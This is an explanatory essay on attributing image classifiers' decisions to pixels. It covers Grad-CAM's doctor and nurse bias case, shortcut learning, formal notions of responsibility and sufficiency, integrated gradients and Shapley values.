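# The attribution problem in image classifiers: which pixels are responsible for a network's decision

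## The question and the doctor and nurse classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "doctor" and "nurse". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014, has about 138 million weights in its original form. Anyone who has the network can run it and see the scores, but nobody can find the reason for a score by reading the weights. The attribution problem is to determine how much each pixel in a given image contributed to a given network's score for a given class. An answer is a list of numbers called an attribution, which researchers usually draw over the image as a heat map, called an attribution map or saliency map.

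Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) illustrate the problem with a small experiment in *Grad-CAM*. They took a VGG-16 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and fine-tuned it (continued its training on new pictures) to tell doctors from nurses. The new pictures were the top 250 results for each class from a popular image search engine. The network did well on validation images, which came from the same search engine, but it got only 82% right on a test set with a more even mix of men and women in each job.

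To find out why, Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, the method that gave their paper its name, which combines a late layer of the network with the gradient of the class score to produce a coarse attribution map. The maps highlighted faces and hair. The network also labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, without changing the number of images per class, and trained the network again. The retrained network got 90% right on the more balanced test set, and its example maps highlighted a white coat, a stethoscope and a nurse's short sleeves.

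Some of this is a matter of counting and some of it is a matter of looking at pictures. The size of the training set, the two gender shares and the two test accuracies are counts. The claim about where the maps lay before and after retraining rests, as far as the published evidence goes, on three example photographs in an appendix. Selvaraju and colleagues give no figure for how many maps fell on faces, how many of the errors ran along gender lines, how large the test set was, or how good the "good" validation accuracy was. If the test set held 100 pictures, the whole gain from 82% to 90% is eight pictures. The experiment is a demonstration, and a rather good one, but it can't bear the weight of a general claim about how often such maps expose a biased network. (A count of maps for a doctor and nurse dataset did come later, in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*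 (2020).)

In two of the three photographs, the biased network called a doctor a nurse, and its map highlighted the face and hairstyle. The retrained network classified both correctly, and its map highlighted the coat and stethoscope. Both networks correctly identified the nurse in the third photograph, so the difference between them was visible only in their maps. The biased network's map highlighted her face, while the retrained network's map highlighted her short sleeves.

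### From pixels to a score

What a network receives is a block of numbers. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three of them, for red, green and blue, and VGG-16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers in all. The network multiplies, adds and clips these numbers through layer after layer and ends with one number for each class, the class score (also called the logit). A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If $s_c$ is the score of class $c$, its probability is

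$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. With two classes only the difference between the scores matters. A score of 3 for "doctor" and 1 for "nurse" gives "doctor" a probability of 88%, and so does a score of 8 against 6.

Grad-CAM and many other attribution methods work on the score before the softmax. Suppose a hospital corridor in the background raises the "doctor" and "nurse" scores by the same amount. An attribution of the "doctor" score should then give the corridor credit, even though it did not affect the choice between doctor and nurse.

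Most of the methods also need the gradient of the score with respect to the image, which lists how sensitive the score is to each of the image's 150,528 numbers. The sensitivity to one number is the change in the score divided by the change in that number, when the number is raised by a tiny amount and the rest stay fixed. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same algorithm to compute how sensitive the network's error is to each weight, and changes the weights accordingly. Attribution keeps the weights fixed and computes how sensitive the score is to the values in the image or an inner layer.

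*Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes the gradient as a straight-line approximation to the network. Close to the image at hand, the score behaves roughly like

$$S_c(\mathbf{x}) \approx \mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x} + b$$

with $\mathbf{x}$ for the pixel values, $\mathbf{w}$ for the gradient and $b$ for a constant. The words "close to" matter a good deal here. The true score is a highly non-linear function of the image, so the gradient describes the effect of slightly brighter or darker pixels. It needn't describe what would happen to the score if the stethoscope were gone.

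VGG-16 is a convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides small filters (3 by 3 grids of weights, in this network) across its input, and each filter produces a number at every position that measures how well the input there matches the filter's pattern. These numbers form a grid called a feature map, which is like a blurry picture with bright spots where the pattern occurs. Filters in the early layers match edges and patches of colour. Later layers take earlier feature maps as input, and their filters match larger things, such as parts of objects. The maps shrink through the network, and in the last convolutional layers of VGG-16 each map is 14 by 14 cells.

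Selvaraju and colleagues chose those last layers because they expected them to offer the best compromise between identifying a pattern and locating it. The resulting map is coarse. Each cell of the grid covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so a head in a full-length photograph fills about two cells by two. The map can separate the head from the chest, where the stethoscope hangs, but it is unlikely to separate the hair from the face. The paper's description of the biased network as relying on the "face / hairstyle" is about as precise as the method allows.

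Vision transformers, a newer design from 2020, start by cutting the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turning each patch into a list of numbers. Their layers then mix information among the patches. At that patch size, an image of the size VGG-16 takes gives 196 patches, and a patch is a natural unit to credit. A feature is whatever unit receives credit. It can be a single colour value, a pixel, a patch or a whole region such as "the coat", and the choice affects what an answer means.

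### How a hairstyle gets into the score

Training starts from some set of weights. The network computes scores for a batch of labelled pictures, and a formula called the loss measures how far the resulting probabilities are from the labels. The training procedure then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this for many batches. Nothing in this process refers to medicine or to what a doctor is. Using any pixel pattern that helps separate the doctor pictures from the nurse pictures lowers the loss, so training shifts the weights towards using it.

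In the search-engine pictures, gender was a strong pattern of this kind. A rule that labels every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would get 78% of the doctors and 93% of the nurses right. If the classes are the same size, its overall accuracy is 85.5%, without using a coat or a stethoscope. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task.

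In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other places, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had been sorting by location and not by shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels (the moons are smaller). Nothing in those pictures favours shape, the rule a person would take for granted, over the other two, so fitting them more carefully would not have led the network to it.

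The shortcut a network learns depends on its design as well as its data. The network in the toy case was fully connected, meaning that every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network couldn't have learned the location shortcut, but convolutional networks learn other shortcuts. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so grass is a good predictor of "cow", and networks that seem to recognise cows well have failed on a cow at the beach. Collecting more photographs does not reliably fix this, since most of the additional cows will be standing on grass too.

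Unlike stars and moons, doctors are defined by a qualification, which no pixel shows. The white coat and the stethoscope, like a short haircut, only tend to go with the label (plenty of nurses carry stethoscopes). The coat and stethoscope still count as object evidence, meaning visible things that bear on the class itself, and most people would accept them as reasons for the answer "doctor". Few would accept the haircut, but the loss has no term for that difference.

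### Why accuracy leaves the reasons open

The standard test of a trained classifier is its accuracy on pictures it didn't see in training. These usually come from a random split of one collection, so the test pictures have the same imbalances as the training pictures. A network that relies on hair can therefore score as well as one that relies on coats. Geirhos and colleagues write of their toy case that it is impossible to tell the three rules apart as long as the test pictures resemble the training pictures.

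The result can be worse than a tie. The figures in the next table are invented, but they fit the published accuracies of 82% and 90% if men and women were each split evenly between the two jobs in the test set. Pictures that "fit the pattern" show male doctors or female nurses, and they made up 85.5% of the search results.

| | Pictures that fit the pattern | Pictures that break it | Search-engine mix | Balanced test set |
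|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased network | 100% | 64% | 95% | 82% |
| Retrained network | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The biased network is five percentage points more accurate on the search-engine mix. An engineer who compared the networks' accuracy on those pictures alone would have picked the one that relies on faces and hair.

The same arithmetic limits how much the biased network can have relied on gender. On an evenly balanced test set, a network that used only gender would get 50% right. This one got 82%, so it was right on at least 64% of the pictures that break the pattern, and it must have used something besides gender. The accuracy figures suggest that the network combined gender with other cues in unknown proportions, although the example maps, which highlight faces and hair, make it look as if it used gender alone.

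Inspecting the training data would not settle the matter, because the counts of 78% and 93% show that a shortcut was available but not how much this network relied on it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) argues that a single training procedure can produce many networks that are equally accurate on held-out data but can behave very differently in use. Its examples come from computer vision, medical imaging and several other fields. If that holds for doctors and nurses, two networks fine-tuned on the same 500 photographs could rely on hair to different degrees, and the photographs alone would not reveal which network relied on it more.

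A balanced test set works better, and the biased network's drop to 82% accuracy on one revealed the problem. But somebody has to think of gender before they can balance for it, and the people who collected the cow photographs had no particular reason to think of grass. A drop in accuracy also doesn't show whether the network relies on hair, faces or something else that differs between the men and women in the pictures. And because accuracy is an average over many pictures, we can't use it to distinguish the two networks' decisions on the one nurse whom both labelled correctly.

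For her photograph, as for any other, the question is how much each part of the picture raised or lowered the score. If a network classifies someone as a "doctor", we want to know how much of that result came from the stethoscope and white coat, and how much came from the person looking like a man.

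## What it means for a pixel to be responsible

Asking how much a stethoscope contributed to a "doctor" score means comparing the picture with one that lacks the stethoscope. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made this comparison part of their definition of the attribution problem. They represent the network as a function $F$ that takes $n$ numbers and returns one. The picture at hand is the input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$. A second input $x'$, the baseline, stands for the absence of the features being credited. An attribution of the prediction at $x$ relative to $x'$ is then a list of $n$ numbers

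$$A_F(x, x') = (a_1, \ldots, a_n)$$

where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. For VGG-16, $n$ is 150,528.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the baseline on the grounds that when people blame something, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A pixel always has some colour, so someone has to choose a stand-in for its absence. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black image.

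The definition specifies the form of an answer but not what "contribution" means, so even a list of 150,528 zeros satisfies it. Many methods therefore also require completeness, meaning that the contributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. If the "doctor" score is 3 on the photograph and 0 on the black image, the contributions must sum to 3. This rules out the list of zeros but still allows infinitely many others.

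### Which output, which features, which sign

In the definition above, $F$ returns a number between 0 and 1, which suggests a probability. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) uses the class score instead. It treats an attribution method as a function of a network, an image and a class, so the same photograph has one map for "doctor" and another for "nurse".

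The choice between score and probability changes the answer. With two classes, the sensitivity of the probability $p$ of "doctor" to one pixel value is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial s_{\text{doctor}}}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial s_{\text{nurse}}}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The hospital corridor raises both scores equally, so it gets no attribution for the probability. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every pixel (about 0.1 when $p$ is 88%), so it makes the whole map fainter without changing its pattern.

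Explaining the probability therefore already compares classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), which reimplemented a method of this kind, also concludes that working backwards from the softmax gives a more relevant contrastive explanation than working from the scores. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes the difference as one between "Why P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?". One can also attribute the difference between two class scores directly, as *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does, though it credits automatically extracted concepts rather than pixels. According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), attributions of scores and of probabilities grow more alike as the number of classes increases. If so, the choice between them matters most in a two-class network such as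 the doctor and nurse classifier.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered a network in a way that changed maps of its class scores but not maps of its probabilities. They took VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and added ten times the summed activity in the top left cell of the last pooling layer to every class score. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged for any image. But Grad-CAM maps of the altered scores highlighted the top left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog.

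Lerma and Lucas present this as a weakness of methods that work on scores. One can also read the corner maps as correct, since the altered scores do depend on the corner. On that reading, the mistake is to explain a single score when the decision depends only on differences between scores.

The choice of features is also open. The formal definition assigns contributions to single colour values, but a reader of the map wants to know about pixels or about the coat. Gevaert and colleagues mention two ways to merge the contributions of a pixel's three colour values, by their average or by their largest absolute value. Suppose the contributions are +0.5 for red, −0.6 for green and +0.1 for blue. The average is 0 and the largest absolute value is 0.6, so the pixel is blank on the map with the first method and bright with the second.

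Larger regions raise the same difficulty. Gevaert and colleagues give a segment of the image the average attribution of its pixels. If a coat covers 5,000 pixels that contribute 2.0 in total, and a stethoscope covers 500 pixels that contribute 1.0, the stethoscope has the higher average but the coat has the higher sum, and only the sums satisfy completeness.

The example with the three colours also shows that a contribution can be negative, meaning that the feature lowered the output, and that taking absolute values discards the sign. A "doctor" map that displays only the sizes of contributions could highlight a nurse's short sleeves because they lowered the "doctor" score, and a viewer would probably take them for evidence of "doctor". When the output is a difference between two class scores, as in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, the sign also shows which class the feature favours.

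### Four meanings of "responsible"

Even with the output, the features and the baseline fixed, people mean different things when they call a feature responsible. To distinguish these meanings, consider a toy case with two features, the coat and the stethoscope, each either present (1) or absent (0). In one network, the "doctor" score is the larger of the two values (max), so it is 1 if either feature is present. In another, it is the smaller (min), so it is 1 only if both are present.

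| Coat | Stethoscope | Score = max | Score = min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The photograph shows both features and the baseline shows neither, so both networks' outputs rise from 0 on the baseline to 1 on the photograph. We want to know how much the coat contributed to that increase.

In one sense, the coat is responsible if it is necessary, meaning that the score falls without it. Removing only the coat leaves the max score at 1 but lowers the min score to 0. In another sense, the coat is responsible if it is sufficient, meaning that it produces the score by itself. With the coat alone, the max score is 1 and the min score is 0. In a third sense, the coat is responsible for a share of the total score. The two features are interchangeable in both networks, so any rule that gives interchangeable features equal shares must assign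 1/2 to each. When features are not interchangeable, different reasonable rules can give different shares.

The remaining meaning comes from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), and their leading example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single voter made the difference, yet it would be odd to hold that nobody who voted for him was a cause of his winning. Chockler and Halpern count a vote as a cause if the result would depend on it after some other votes had changed. The degree of responsibility is

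$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

where $k$ is the fewest other changes that make the vote critical. In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch before one vote decides the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election $k$ is 0 and each winning vote has degree 1. A vote for the loser has degree 0.

The same count applies to the coat. Under max, the coat becomes critical once the stethoscope is removed, so $k$ is 1 and the degree is 1/2. Under min, the coat is already critical, so its degree is 1.

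| Question about the coat | Score = max | Score = min |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the score fall without it? | 0 | 1 |
| What is the score with the coat alone? | 1 | 0 |
| What is its share of the total? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| What is its degree of responsibility? | 1/2 | 1 |

The row for shares is a problem because an attribution that satisfies completeness is a list of shares. Two networks that respond in opposite ways to removing the coat get exactly the same attribution. The shares are correct, but a reader can't tell from them what removing the coat would do.

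Testing only for necessity or only for sufficiency can also miss gender bias in the doctor and nurse classifier. If we replace the stethoscope in the table with "looks male", a man in a white coat gets the full score under max, and hiding his face and hair doesn't change it. Someone who tested only for necessity would conclude that his looks played no part, although the network would also call a man in a plain shirt a doctor. Under min, a man's face without the coat scores 0, so a test of sufficiency alone would miss the bias. But a woman in a white coat also scores 0, and hiding the face of a man in a white coat would reveal the problem by lowering his score to 0.

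There is some evidence that the fraction 1/(1+k) matches how people use the word "responsibility". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of findings from the social sciences, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on how people assign responsibility to members of a group. In a game of counting triangles, Chockler and Halpern's model predicted participants' judgements more accurately than either a simple counterfactual model or one based on how far each player's count was from the right one. Those judgements were about people, however, and Chockler and Halpern distinguish their measure from moral responsibility because it ignores intentions and the alternatives open to the agent.

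They also discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle that either rock would shatter. In the simplest model this is the max case, so each throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In a fuller model, Suzy's rock arrives first, so her degree rises to 1 and Billy's throw is not a cause. Timing can't break the tie in a photograph, because the network receives the coat and the stethoscope at the same time.

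The degree depends heavily on the choice of features. If a coat has 1,001 pixels and a network outputs "doctor" whenever more than half of them are visible, the situation is equivalent to a vote of 1,001–0, and each pixel's degree of responsibility is 1/501. If the whole coat is treated as one feature, its degree is 1. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) applies the formula to single pixels, with $k$ as the size of the smallest set of other pixels that makes the pixel critical. The formula also needs a yes-or-no outcome, such as "doctor is the top class", whereas a drop in score or a share can take any value.

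### Sufficient sets of pixels

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) uses sufficiency to define an explanation as a set of pixels instead of a list of contributions. The set must be enough for the network to give its original answer when a preset value masks all the other pixels. It must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it is enough. It needn't be the smallest such set in the image, and there may be several. In the toy case, the max network has two explanations, the coat and the stethoscope, while the min network has one, which contains both. In one photograph of a starfish, Chockler and colleagues found four separate sets of pixels, each enough for the network to answer "starfish".

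An exact search is infeasible for real images because a 224-by-224-pixel image has $2^{50{,}176}$ subsets of pixels, and Chockler and colleagues prove that the problem is intractable in general. Their program, ReX, approximates the answer by cutting the image at random into four rectangles, testing the combinations of masked and visible rectangles, and subdividing the rectangles that are enough to keep the original class. By default, it repeats this from 20 random starts and averages the results into a ranking of pixels. It then reveals pixels from the top of the ranking until the network returns the original class. The resulting set is sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels. Across four collections of images, the average set took up about 3–4% of the image for two convolutional networks and 14–22% for a vision transformer.

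Chockler and colleagues also define a pixel's "degree of sufficient responsibility" as one divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. In the toy case, this gives the coat 1 under max and 1/2 under min, the reverse of the 2004 measure. The values differ because the 2004 measure is lower when other features could have produced the same decision, while the newer one is lower when the feature is sufficient only in combination with others. However, the ranking step in ReX, as the paper's text describes it, counts masked regions and uses the older formula, 1/(k+1). Readers of this literature should therefore check which measure "responsibility" refers to.

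A set of pixels that is enough to produce a classification on a blank background may not be enough when more of the image is visible. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a photograph that ResNet50, another common convolutional network, classifies as a ladybug. A small set of its pixels also gives "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number) changes the answer to "eft", a young newt. Kelly and Chockler therefore also define a stricter kind of explanation, which has to keep the same answer whichever of the other pixels are visible.

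A network can also give its original answer on a sufficient set with very little confidence. In another of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet50 gives "washbasin" a probability of 0.6 on the whole image and 0.04 on the sufficient set. With 1,000 classes, 0.04 can still be the highest probability. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) notes the same problem. It uses such sets because standard measures of overlap and distance can compare them.

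Kelly and Chockler respond by looking for a set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary, so that masking it changes the answer. They call such a set "complete", a use of the word unrelated to contributions that sum to a total. For the washbasin, masking this set changed the answer to "toilet seat". The set alone gave a probability of about 0.76, higher than the whole image did, so some of the remaining pixels must have lowered the probability, as features with negative contributions would. When they also required the set to match the original confidence, its average size rose to about 53% of the image, compared with about 4% for sufficiency alone. The network's confidence therefore depended on much more of the image than the 4% that was enough for the label, so it would be wrong to say that the network used only that 4%.

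The doctor and nurse classifier has only two classes, so it has to label even a fully masked image as one or the other. If it labels that image "nurse", then the empty set of pixels is sufficient for "nurse", and under the definition of Chockler and colleagues, the empty set is the explanation of every "nurse" decision. The definition is consistent, but it would be useless for half of the decisions in that experiment.

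Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, avoid this by preserving a number instead of a label. Their method, SEAMS, looks for a small soft mask (each pixel gets a value between 0 and 1) that keeps a chosen output close to its original value. Distorted and blurred copies of the picture fill in the rest. The chosen output can be a class probability or one of the network's internal representations of the image, and different choices give different masks. They also report that networks of different designs often need different regions, even when the masks preserve their outputs about equally well. A sufficient set of pixels therefore depends on the network and the chosen output as well as the picture.

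### Questions that resemble attribution

Sensitivity to small changes, which the gradient measures, can be zero where a contribution is large. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-number example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, the clipping step in many networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ grows from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, only $x$ can explain the rise, yet the gradient at 2 is zero. The same may be true of a coat that is so plainly a coat that making it slightly greyer doesn't change the "doctor" score.

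Conversely, Trędowicz and colleagues point out that a pixel may have a large gradient even though the network could do without it, because the rest of the image contains the same information. They also class integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, as a measure of sensitivity to small changes. This seems mistaken, because the method adds up gradients all the way from the baseline to the image, and in the example above it gives $x$ the full contribution of 1.

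Lerma and Lucas observe that maps like those of Grad-CAM are good at showing where the object of the predicted class is, but that this does not necessarily explain the network's output. The object's surroundings can also affect the output. If a network recognises cows by the grass, for example, a correct attribution will lie mostly outside the cow. Sundararajan and colleagues found that their method credited pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly.

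Chockler and colleagues write that a good explanation should reveal the information a model uses, even if it is not intuitive to a human. But one of their measures of quality is how much of an explanation falls inside an outline that a person has drawn around the object. If a network relies on a shortcut in the background, this measure would penalise the correct explanation.

Researchers who study human vision also use the word "saliency", for how strongly parts of a picture draw the eye. A model of this kind of saliency can accurately predict where people look without reference to any classifier, so its predictions would not change if the biased doctor and nurse network were replaced with the retrained one. It would probably highlight the face in both cases, because faces attract attention. An attribution map, however, has to change when the network's use of the face changes.

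Attribution in this sense also concerns one network, not how useful features are in general. Gevaert and colleagues distinguish how important a feature is to a particular model from how informative it is in the data. A stethoscope may be an excellent clue to who is a doctor in a set of photographs even if a given network does not use it.

Finally, one can trace a decision to the network's training examples. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call this data attribution in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They discuss it alongside feature attribution and component attribution, which credits parts of the network such as single neurons. The most direct form of data attribution leaves out one training example, trains the network again and measures how the output changes. Doing this for each of the 500 search-engine photographs would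 take 500 more rounds of training, which is why many methods only approximate it. The result would be a list of photographs, perhaps mostly of men in white coats, that pushed the network towards "doctor" for a given picture. The list would help someone decide which pictures to add or remove, but it would not show whether the network had learned to associate "doctor" with the coat or with the man.

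## Rules for dividing a score among pixels

Suppose an attribution map for the "doctor" score highlights a man's face. The network may rely on the face, or the attribution method may be wrong, and the map looks the same in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for ways to test attribution methods. One test changes the pixels with the largest contributions and measures how far the score drops. But the changed images can look unnatural, and the score may drop only because the training data contained nothing like them. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box around the object but, like the outline measure in the previous section, it can give a correct map a low mark. They could think of no test that separated the effects of altered images, faults in the network and faults in the attribution method.

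They therefore turned to axioms, rules that any reasonable method should obey on every network. A proof can show that a method obeys an axiom, and a single counterexample, even a function of one number, can show that it doesn't. Neither requires judging whether a map looks right. The argument then depends on whether the axioms are good.

### The axioms

Sensitivity (a) requires that if the image and the baseline differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature receives a non-zero contribution. Sensitivity (b), also called the dummy axiom, requires a contribution of zero for any feature that the function ignores, such as $x_2$ in $F(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1$.

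The gradient violates sensitivity (a) on the earlier example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, because the output rises by 1 between the baseline 0 and the input 2 but the gradient at 2 is zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, also gives zero.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently engineers have built them. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair:

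$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$$

If $x_1$ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. If it is less than 1, neither expression is positive, so both outputs are 0. DeepLIFT works backwards through a network and replaces the gradient at each unit with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), both networks output 1. In $f$, the input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves everything it passes back and arrives at (1.5, −0.5). In $g$, the input and output of the outer ReLU both go from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT arrives at (2, −1). The attribution problem as defined concerns only how the output depends on the input, though someone studying the inner workings of the networks might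 want to see this difference.

Linearity requires that if a function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. For example, the doctor and nurse classifier's decision depends on the "doctor" score minus the "nurse" score. Under linearity, the map for that difference is the "doctor" map minus the "nurse" map.

Completeness, the requirement that contributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, is most useful where the size of the output matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. It also makes it meaningful to add up the contributions of a group of features. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target. In one molecule, they found that pairs of bonded atoms together contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

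Sundararajan and colleagues write that completeness implies sensitivity (a). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this isn't true of attribution methods in general. If only the stethoscope differs between image and baseline, a method could satisfy completeness by assigning the whole change in score to the coat, but it would violate sensitivity (a) because the stethoscope would get nothing.

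Symmetry requires two features to get equal contributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline. The coat and stethoscope in the max and min networks meet these conditions, so each received 1/2.

### Integrated gradients

The method that Sundararajan and colleagues designed to meet these axioms is called integrated gradients. It starts at the baseline and moves in a straight line to the image, so with a black baseline the photograph gradually brightens from black. At each point it computes the gradient of the score. A feature's contribution is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by the total change in the feature:

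$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the function that defeated the gradient, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so

$$\mathrm{IG}(2) = (2 - 0)\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1\, d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^1 0\, d\alpha\right) = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

and $x$ gets credit for the entire rise.

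Completeness follows from the way a score changes along a path. In one tiny step, each feature changes a little, and the change in the score is the sum, over all features, of the gradient times the change in the feature. Integrated gradients keeps a separate running total for each feature. When we add up the totals at the end of the path, we recover every change in the score along the way:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))\, d\alpha = F(x) - F(x')$$

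A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

In the example above, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly non-linear. By completeness, the contributions should add up to roughly the difference in score. If they don't, the user should increase $m$.

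The signs of the contributions can also be informative. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. In one retinal photograph, the edges of apparent lesions had positive contributions and the interiors had negative ones. They interpreted this as a sign that the network focused on the boundaries.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value, from a 1953 paper on game theory by Lloyd Shapley, divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. The players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the total rises when they join. Because this amount can depend on who has already joined, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. For attribution, the players are features. One version defines $v(S)$ as the score when the features in the set $S$ keep their values from the image and the others take their baseline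 values. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ features, feature $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0). The straight path between them consists of the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$. After the start, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so the gradient is (1, 0). Integrated gradients therefore assigns 1 × 1 = 1 to $x_1$ and 3 × 0 = 0 to $x_2$.

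For the Shapley value, we switch the features one at a time. Raising only $x_1$ gives min(1, 0) = 0, and raising only $x_2$ gives min(0, 3) = 0. Whichever feature comes last therefore receives the full increase:

| Order | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ then $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both answers are complete and defensible. The output is zero unless both features are present, which supports equal shares. But $x_1$ is the bottleneck at the input, so raising $x_2$ from 3 to 4 would have no effect. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective", and I can't see an axiom on their list that would settle it.

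Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought the Shapley value into wide use under the name SHAP. They consider explanations that add up one number for each feature present, and impose three conditions. Local accuracy requires the total to match the network's output, and missingness requires absent features to receive zero. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much to one network's output as to another's, whatever other features are present, its attribution is no lower in the first network. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three conditions.

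SHAP defines $v(S)$ differently, as the network's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. This expectation is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee often approximate it by treating the features as independent.

Computing time is a serious obstacle for images. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that adding them in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, instead runs the network on various combinations of features and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. With the right weights, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. For four features, a combination of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and a combination of two gets 1/8. An exact answer requires every combination, so in practice the method uses a sample. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains a second model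 to estimate the Shapley values in a single pass. This largely solves the speed problem, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the second model has learned its task.

### Do the axioms single out one method?

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the image, but a method could keep running totals in the same way along any other path between them. Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. They cite a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman to claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They also argue that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

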